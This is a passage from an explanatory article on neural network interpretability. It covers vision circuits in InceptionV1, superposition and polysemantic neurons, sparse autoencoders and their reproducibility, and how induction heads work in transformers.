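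Each of these neurons prefers a particular direction. The network could have produced this preference by combining earlier neurons that already had one, or by placing detectors for fine and smooth texture, which had no preferred direction, on opposite sides. The weights suggest the second arrangement. For all fifteen neurons, the strongest weights come from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer. One group excites the neuron where the other inhibits it, and this pattern rotates from one neuron to the next.

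When the researchers tested the two groups with artificial patterns, one group responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle. Exceptions included an earlier neuron that already responds to a contrast between textures but is weighted as if it only detected fine detail.

The outgoing weights suggest that the network uses this information partly to detect boundaries, mainly between objects. Of the twenty neurons in 3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. These boundary detectors respond in much the same way whichever side is sharp, which makes sense because a camera may focus on either the object or the background.

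The dog-head circuit lies deeper in the network and spans four layers. ImageNet includes around a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for them. Olah and colleagues found one pathway for heads facing left and a mirrored one for heads facing right. The two inhibit each other at each stage, which sharpens the difference between them. If a head produces an activation of 10 in the left pathway and 2 in the right, and each subtracts the other's value, the activations after ReLU are 8 and 0. At the end, neurons combine the pathways and respond to heads facing either way.

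The weights depend on position, although the network could have reached much the same result by responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. A neuron for a head with a neck, for instance, is excited by a head only on the correct side. More direct connections also bypass the two pathways, so the left-and-right account is incomplete.

Olah reported that the team tested this circuit in the working network by removing the neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks. The network then misclassified animals that faced right, which shows that InceptionV1 relies on this neuron in the cases its weights suggest. The handmade curve detectors don't provide this kind of evidence, because they show only that an algorithm could detect curves.

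### Small weights and a missing ReLU

All of these accounts focus on the largest weights. A curve detector in 3b has 6,400 weights from 3a (256 neurons at 25 positions), and Olah and colleagues acknowledged they did not understand the role of many of the smaller ones. Small weights can add up. If 5,000 of them contributed 0.02 each, they would add 100 to the total, as much as the perfect arch did in the invented grid. Many of these small contributions probably cancel out, but a person can't tell this by looking only at the large weights.

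The grids also simplify the network. Between 3a and the curve detectors, InceptionV1 condenses the 256 activations into a smaller set, applies ReLU, and then applies the five-by-five weights. The published grids multiply the two sets of weights and omit the ReLU. Suppose an early neuron has a weight of −1 in the first step and the resulting value has a weight of −2 in the next. The grid shows −1 × −2 = 2, which looks like excitation. But if no other neuron is active, that value is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and the early neuron has no effect.

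*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) uses a measurement, rather than judgement by eye, to justify keeping some connections and ignoring others. The researchers removed connections from a network and checked how closely a neuron's activations on 2,000 photographs still followed the original ones. One neuron in AlexNet had 12,864 grids of weights leading to it, counting all the earlier layers. The researchers cut these to 13, few enough for a single diagram that runs back to the pixels, and the activations still correlated highly with the originals. Other neurons' activations quickly diverged from the originals as connections were removed, so not every feature has such a compact circuit.

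The size of a weight was a poorer guide to which connections to keep than an estimate of the connection's effect on the neuron. This makes sense because a large weight from a neuron that rarely fires has little effect. A circuit drawn from the largest weights may therefore include the wrong connections. However, the correlation that Hamblin and colleagues used as their measure would be perfect even if every activation were half its original size, although the next layer would then receive quite different numbers.

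### Tracing circuits automatically

The other limitation is labour. In the 2020 talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. That took thousands of hours, and InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards.

Programs now do much of the tracing. For language models, Ameisen and colleagues published a method in 2025 that produces attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a more readable but approximate substitute. When the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the work in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, its best substitute reached a token accuracy of 59%.

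*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a related method to transformers that classify images. It uses sparse autoencoders to rewrite the residual stream at each layer as a set of features, estimates how strongly each feature affects the answer through later features, and keeps the most important ones. This takes a few seconds per image. In tests on 1,500 photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes, the circuits accounted for 94% of one model's score for the chosen category, and for 82% and 85% in two other models. The links inside the circuits were less complete, since removing a circuit's features at one layer reduced the activation of its later features by only about 54%, so much of their input came from elsewhere.

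Researchers still had to work out what the features meant, and they labelled 6,600 of them by hand. To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature over the whole image, so it can show that a line detector feeds a curve detector but not where the line has to be. The five-by-five grids do show where.

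## What about neurons that respond to several unrelated things?

The circuits in the last section are readable because most of their neurons detect one kind of thing. Many neurons don't. Neuron 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One might suspect a shared shape, since a pair of headlights looks a little like a pair of eyes. But Olah and colleagues found that the optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element that could explain all three. They call such a neuron polysemantic. (A neuron that fires at dogs' heads facing either way doesn't count, because both cases are dogs' heads.)

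Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to read circuits from weights. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings. Suppose one neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, the next responds to lorries and loaves of bread, and the weight between them is 0.4. Training may have made the weight positive because a car front often means a vehicle is present. But a cat face excites the second neuron just as much, and you can't tell from the weight which of the four connections the network relies on.

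### More features than neurons

The car detector described earlier, which responds to windows above wheels, offers a clue to why such neurons exist. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them by the pattern across all the neurons.

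In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

In a small example, a layer outputs only two numbers but represents three features, A, B and C. Each feature has a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, a later layer takes a weighted sum of the two numbers, using that feature's direction as the weights, and applies ReLU.

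| Active features (strength 1) | Layer's activation | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the other two read −0.5, which ReLU removes, so the active feature is recovered exactly. With two active, each reads half its strength, and with all three active they cancel completely. The scheme therefore depends on the features rarely being active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together about 0.03% of the time, but this rises to 50% if each is active half the time.

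The example also shows why the individual numbers are confusing. The first number is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when either B or C is present, so it depends on all three features.

### When superposition pays

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to see whether they would arrive at such arrangements by themselves. The inputs were artificial lists of features, so the researchers knew exactly what there was to represent. Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into fewer numbers and then restore it:

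x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss was the squared error for each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. Without the ReLU, a network with room for m features kept only the m most important. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always active. As they became sparser, meaning more often inactive, the network began to store extra features in superposition, starting with the less important ones.

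The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and a single number to store them in. The network can keep the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Opposite signs work perfectly unless both features are active, when they partly cancel. Suppose that each is active with probability p, and that the first has importance 1 and the second a smaller importance I. Leaving out the bias b, the average loss is

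- I × p / 3 for ignoring the second feature
- (1 + I) × p² / 6 for storing both

The 3 appears because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, and the 6 because the square of the smaller of two such numbers averages 1/6. Storing both is better when p is less than 2I / (1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, p must be below about 18%. Elhage and colleagues found, in trained networks and in formulas of this kind, that the best arrangement switches abruptly as importance or sparsity changes. A feature is ignored, stored in superposition or given a dimension of its own.

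With more features, the arrangements become geometric figures. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes an experiment with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two opposite pairs. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature gives its neighbours a value of 0.31, which ReLU alone does not remove. The network therefore learned a slightly negative bias to cut off these small values, and longer directions to compensate. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), an analysis of the same model, describes a partial phase in which directions overlap and the network still leaves out some features, even though all are equally important.

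These results show that training can produce superposition, but the networks are tiny and were trained on data designed to have sparse features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. So a neuron like 4e:55 does not prove superposition on its own. The car circuit is stronger evidence because the separate feature is visible one layer earlier.

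### Taking the features apart again

If a layer does store features as overlapping directions, one could try to recover the directions and read circuits from those. Researchers mostly attempt this with a sparse autoencoder, which they train on the network's activations. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

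z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activation ĥ is from the original. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. Researchers usually fix its length at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. A common alternative, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they have to find out what each one responds to, much as they do for neurons.

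Counting only the active features might seem more natural than adding up their strengths, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

The loss is lower for short descriptions, which aren't necessarily the ones the network uses. In the triangle example, A and B together produce the activation (0.5, 0.87). If λ is 0.1, describing this as A plus B adds a penalty of 0.2. But (0.5, 0.87) has length 1, so an autoencoder with a fourth feature pointing that way could describe it with a penalty of 0.1. If A and B often occur together, training may well produce an "A and B" feature that the layer never stored separately.

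### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton applied the method in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, training autoencoders on five of the network's early layers. In layer 3b, Gorton used only the branch where the curve detectors are concentrated, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

On the same kind of drawn curves that the original study used, some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded most strongly at orientations between those neurons' peaks. Gorton also decomposed one of the double-curve neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, and found that it contributed mainly to three features: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stricter penalty. In these, the double-curve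 feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger.

Other neurons split in a similar way. One that detects boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. Another, which the original researchers could not classify, split into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters.

Gorton described the work as a very early report that relies on examples. The drawn curves are good evidence that the new directions respond to curves, but they don't show whether later layers use those directions. The double-curve result is also uncertain, because it changed with λ, a penalty setting the researcher chooses. A stricter penalty may have removed a mistake, or it may have split something the network treats as one feature.

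### Do separate runs find the same features?

If an autoencoder recovers features that are really there, a second one trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired up features from two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) in both the encoder and the decoder. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

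Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise. Features overlapped less between larger autoencoders than between smaller ones, and more between autoencoders of the older type, with a penalty on total strength, than between TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as a complete list of the features the model uses.

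In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features failed to reappear. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. The 75% average doesn't contradict the lower figures, because the two studies used different models, autoencoder sizes and matching rules.

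The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues did much less damage to both by removing unstable features than by removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Yet they lay in similar regions in every run, so the autoencoders often found the same region but divided it into features differently.

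Barez and colleagues describe how a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into narrower ones in a larger one. They also describe absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with S may not fire at "short" because a more specific feature for "short" fires instead. Someone who tested only the words at which the S feature fires would miss this failure.

### A case for real units

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best recent argument that there are definite features to find. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed set of M, that the features' directions are well-behaved, and that the combinations that occur are varied enough. They prove that this set is then unique in the sense that no other set can describe all of the activations with fewer than K features per activation. Any smaller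 set needs at least 2K features for some activations.

Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". This partly addresses the problem of the invented "A and B" feature above, because an autoencoder with limited room does better with separate features for A and B when they also occur separately.

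The theory predicts that larger autoencoders will keep the most common features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match at all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method. Some broad features seemed to disappear as the autoencoder grew, then came back at a larger size.

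Together with the GPT-2 results, this is good evidence for a core of common features that doesn't depend on a particular training run. It doesn't show that real activations meet the theorem's assumption, and they may do so only roughly. Autoencoders could also agree partly because of the text, since methods that look for frequent patterns tend to find the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing, still gave features with plausible descriptions.

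### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They could predict about half of it from the original activation with a simple weighted sum, which suggests that some of it consists of ordinary features the autoencoder had not yet learned. In the middle layers, the other part stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, and a new autoencoder trained on it gave less interpretable features. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. If these trends continue, larger autoencoders alone won't eliminate the error.

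How much an autoencoder explains also depends on its training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in activations than general-purpose ones. So some of what general-purpose autoencoders leave unexplained is learnable, but appears too rarely in general text for them to learn it.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered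 43%. Each autoencoder had room for all 3,200 features, so lack of space can't explain the misses.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models with some weights fixed at random values, or with the autoencoder's directions kept close to random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well descriptions of features predicted when those features fired, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model. They had still learned something, because part of each was free to adapt, but the results suggest that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

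### Autoencoders and simple probes

Researchers can also judge the features by testing them on a task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues built probes for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Some probes used autoencoder features, and others used the raw activations with standard methods such as logistic regression, which learns one weight for each activation. The researchers expected the features to help most when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

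They found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. With plenty of balanced data, their selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered average performance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on artificial data with known features. Logistic regression reached an F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. F1 counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

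Defenders of the method reply that these are the wrong tests. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that autoencoders may be worse for known concepts but argues that they are powerful for finding unknown ones, such as an unsuspected property of patients' records that predicts their health. The distinction is fair and fits how Gorton used autoencoders, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using autoencoders to find misleading patterns and faulty labels in data. The autoencoders found them, but so did simpler methods.

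### Are features still the basic units?

The claim that features are the basic units of a network holds only in a weaker form. Single neurons can't be the units in general, since 4e:55 responds to at least three different things and the car feature has no neuron of its own after 4c. Directions are better candidates, and the common ones recur in separate runs. But the full list depends on the starting weights, the size of the autoencoder, the strictness of the penalty and the data. Barez and colleagues advise treating a learned set of features as one valid approximate description among several.

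Curves may show why there is no single list of features. If the layer represents orientation as a continuous loop, as Fel and colleagues argue, then an autoencoder can divide the loop into ten sections or twenty, starting anywhere, and every section will look like a sensible curve detector. Gorton's missing detectors would then be parts of the loop where no neuron happened to peak. They would be real in that the layer represents those orientations, but it would make little sense to look for an exact number of curve features.

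Even a correct list of features would not make the circuits easy to read. In the triangle, a later neuron that reads A also has weights of −0.5 from both B and C, only because the directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central problem in moving from explaining a model's answer to one prompt to describing how its circuits work in general.

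## What is an induction head and how does it work?

Overlapping features make it hard to say what a weight between two neurons means, but researchers know exactly what each token entering or leaving a language model is. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used this to work out what induction heads do. They studied small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, in which they could express a head's weights in terms of tokens.

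If token B came after token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

For example, the models in this research split "Dursleys", from the first Harry Potter book, into "D", "urs" and "leys". Once the name has appeared in the text, an induction head can predict "leys" when "urs" appears again. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. After the head copies one token, it can use that token to predict the next, and so repeat a whole passage. The name comes from inductive reasoning, here the inference that whatever followed a token last time will probably follow it again.

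Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They also investigate whether these heads produce in-context learning, in which a model uses its prompt to predict better or do a new task.

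### Queries, keys and values

At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream x by three matrices of weights. The results are three short lists, often of 64 or 128 numbers:

query = W_Q x

key = W_K x

value = W_V x

The query and key determine how much one position attends to another, and the value is the information that the head moves. To get the score between position i and an earlier position j, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at j, number by number, and adds up the products. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

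attention(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (e^score(i, 1) + … + e^score(i, i))

The sum stops at i because the model has no access to later tokens. The head adds up the values, each weighted by its share of the attention. It then multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

Elhage and colleagues rewrote this by multiplying the four matrices together in pairs:

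score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output at i = sum over j of attention(i, j) × W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The computation is the same, but the new form separates two jobs. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there. For a head in the first layer, one can also include the matrix W_E, which turns tokens into embeddings, and the matrix W_U, which turns the final residual stream into logits:

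QK circuit = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

OV circuit = W_U W_OV W_E

Each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK circuit gives the attention score between a current token and an earlier one. An entry in the OV circuit gives the effect that attending to a particular earlier token has on one possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search for the largest ones or calculate summary statistics.

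The separation between the QK and OV circuits explains some odd mistakes. A one-layer model may have a head that raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". The same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but its OV circuit receives only "keep", so it raises "mind" and "bay" after either word. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

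### Why one layer is not enough

After the text "cat sat mat cat", an induction head should predict "sat". To do this, it has to attend from the final "cat" to "sat", because "sat" came after an earlier "cat". But in the first layer, the key at "sat" depends only on that token and its position, not on the token before it. A head there could easily match the final "cat" with the first one, but it would then copy "cat" instead of "sat".

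One-layer models have a cruder form of copying. In one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy earlier tokens to a significant degree, but only where the training text made those tokens plausible. Such a head might predict "sat" after "cat" because the two words often go together, but it would fail on a pair of tokens that don't.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can do the job only if it is very large. Suppose that a one-layer transformer has h heads and uses lists of m numbers with p bits each. If it solves the task for every text of n tokens, then

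h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some constant c. If the text becomes ten times as long, this minimum size also becomes ten times as large. A two-layer transformer needs only one head in each layer, and its numbers need a precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

The proof uses sequences of pairs, such as 0 1, ? 0, 0 1, followed by a final "?". The correct prediction is the token that followed the earlier "?", here 0. In a single layer, keys and values don't depend on neighbouring tokens, so the second tokens of the pairs (1, 0 and 1) contribute the same amount to each head's output wherever the earlier "?" is. That contribution must be enough to give the right answer for every possible position of the "?", so it must preserve all of the second tokens. The number of bits it needs therefore grows with the length of the text. A large one-layer model can still succeed on short texts.

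### The two-head mechanism

In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can supply the missing information. This head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous token's identity into the residual stream. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from these copies and its query from the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head goes into the keys of another. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values.

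The steps are easy to follow by hand with one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Let "cat" be (1, 0, 0), "sat" be (0, 1, 0) and "mat" be (0, 0, 1). Each position has a residual stream of six numbers, three for its own token and three for the token before it. The last three are zero until the previous-token head fills them in.

| Position | Own token | Record of the previous token | Score from position 4 | Attention from position 4 |
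|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cat) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 (sat) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 (mat) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 (cat) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head's query at position 4 is that position's token times 5, or (5, 0, 0), and its keys are the records. Only position 2's record has "cat" as the previous token, so position 2 scores 5 and the others score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, softmax gives position 2 a share of 148 / (148 + 3), or about 0.98. The values are the positions' own tokens, so the head's output is about (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which is almost exactly the vector for "sat".

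As a formula, if tⱼ is the one-hot vector of the token at position j, the score is

score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁, where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

Here W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The induction head compares the current token with token j − 1, although it attends to position j. In the example, W has 5 along its diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

The example leaves out two complications that arise in real heads. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a score of 5 would give the right position only about 13% of the attention, because the other 999 positions each take a small share. A score of 12 would bring it back to 99%. When the current token has no earlier copy, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text, from which they copy almost nothing.

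Token embeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. This leaves room for an earlier head to store a record in the remaining dimensions, even though real residual streams are not divided into labelled parts.

The previous-token head has to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. These models encode each position with waves, which work a little like the hand of a clock. If the hand moves 10 degrees with each token, weights that turn it back 10 degrees make a query match the previous position.

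Looking at one head's attention alone can be misleading. The first "cat" gets less than 1% of the induction head's attention, but the prediction depends on it completely, because the previous-token head copied it to position 2. Methods that measure importance by making small changes could also miss this dependence, because when a head already gives a position 98% of its attention, raising that position's score from 5 to 6 only increases its share to about 99%.

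### Evidence in two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues first looked for pairs of heads that work together. To measure K-composition between an earlier and a later head, they calculated

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

with W_QK from the later head and W_OV from the earlier one. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. If the earlier head writes only to dimensions from which the later head's keys don't read, the result is zero. The researchers then subtracted the value they would expect for random matrices.

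In the diagram the researchers first published, the only significant composition was K-composition, and all of it came from a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that used its output were the induction heads. The researchers later published a correction because their software had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, which produced a measure that responds strongly to induction and filters out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but other links appear. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

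Composition shows that two heads are connected, but not that the connection matches identical tokens. To match them, the matrix W in the formula above has to give high scores when the two tokens are the same. Similarly, the OV circuit has to make a token raise its own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested for both properties using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a combination of tokens that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that the combination promotes itself. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

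The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but this does not make the argument circular. Strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not require positive eigenvalues in the OV circuits.

Another weakness of the test, which the researchers acknowledged, is that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues without copying every token. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own logit by 1. Positive eigenvalues therefore show only that a matrix copies tokens on average.

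The behavioural test was to run the model on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Nothing like this text occurs in training, and knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current token.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a further test in a comment that accompanies the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Scherlis and colleagues had found the same two kinds of head in their own two-layer models. They replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered about 65%. Adding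 matches of two tokens in a row ([A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C]) recovered another 10%.

Researchers compared hand-built curve detectors with the real ones only on drawings, whereas here the simplified parts had to work inside the model. The simplification works very well for the previous-token head, but it misses about a quarter of the effect of the induction head's attention. Exact matching is therefore only part of what the induction head does, even in a model this small.

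Matching two tokens is useful because a single token may have several continuations. In the text "the cat the mat the", positions 2 and 4 both record "the" as the previous token, so the head in the example would split its attention between "cat" and "mat". A head that also matched the token before "the" could distinguish between them.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same division of labour in a two-layer transformer that learned a minimal matching and copying task. The first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and the second-layer heads became induction heads.

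### The prefix-matching score

Calculating eigenvalues for every pair of heads is impractical in a large model, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a sequence of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by a second copy, r′₁ to r′₅₀. Averaged over the tokens of the second copy, the prefix-matching score is

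(1/50) × sum over i from 1 to 50 of attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

For the last token, r₅₁ is the first token of the second copy. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.01. In the cat example, 0.98 of the attention from the final "cat" goes to the correct position.

Studies differ in the test sequence and cut-off they use. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 128 tokens and counts any head with a score above 0.3 as an induction head, while Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear group of heads at the high end, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary, and two studies of the same model may count different heads.

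A high prefix-matching score is also not enough to show that a head is an induction head, because the head must also copy, meaning it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit.

### Copying a position instead of a token

A head can find the right token in more than one way, and the prefix-matching score doesn't distinguish between them. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the cat example, it would work as follows.

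1. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the previous "cat" at position 1.
2. It copies the position, 1, into the residual stream at position 4.
3. The induction head's query shifts this position forward by one and attends to position 2.
4. The head copies the token there, "sat".

This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output goes into the induction head's query. It also matches tokens before shifting by one position, whereas the first mechanism does the reverse. There, every position stores the token before it in advance, whether or not a later match uses it. Here, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token, and the induction head then attends to the position after that copy.

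The second mechanism requires the residual stream to contain position information, because a head can only copy what is there. GPT-2 adds a position code to the stream. The small models of Elhage and colleagues add it only when they compute queries and keys, and rotary attention, a popular method in newer models, also keeps it out of the stream. *Induction heads—illustrated*, an online walkthrough of the circuit, notes that a model without position information in its stream might in theory reconstruct it, but that there was no known evidence of this. It adds that heads that use the second mechanism seem to form less easily.

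Another variant occurs in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides. In "cat sat mat cat [blank]", the blank has no token of its own to use in a query. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), an earlier head copies the preceding "cat" into the blank's position and the first "cat" into the position of "sat". The induction head then matches the two copies, which requires both Q-composition and K-composition. Other heads do the same with the token after the blank. These variants all produce much the same behaviour, but with different circuits.

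### Matching similar tokens

Nothing in the formula requires an exact match. Suppose the example ends with "kitten" instead of "cat", and that the vector for "kitten" overlaps with the one for "cat" by 0.8. The score at position 2 is then 0.8 × 5 = 4, and softmax still gives that position 95% of the attention. Copying can be approximate too, if the OV circuit raises the logits of similar tokens. Olsson and colleagues write this looser form as

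[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

where A* resembles A, and B* resembles B. They looked for it in a model with 13 billion parameters and described three heads. In the table, the copying score runs from −1 to 1.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

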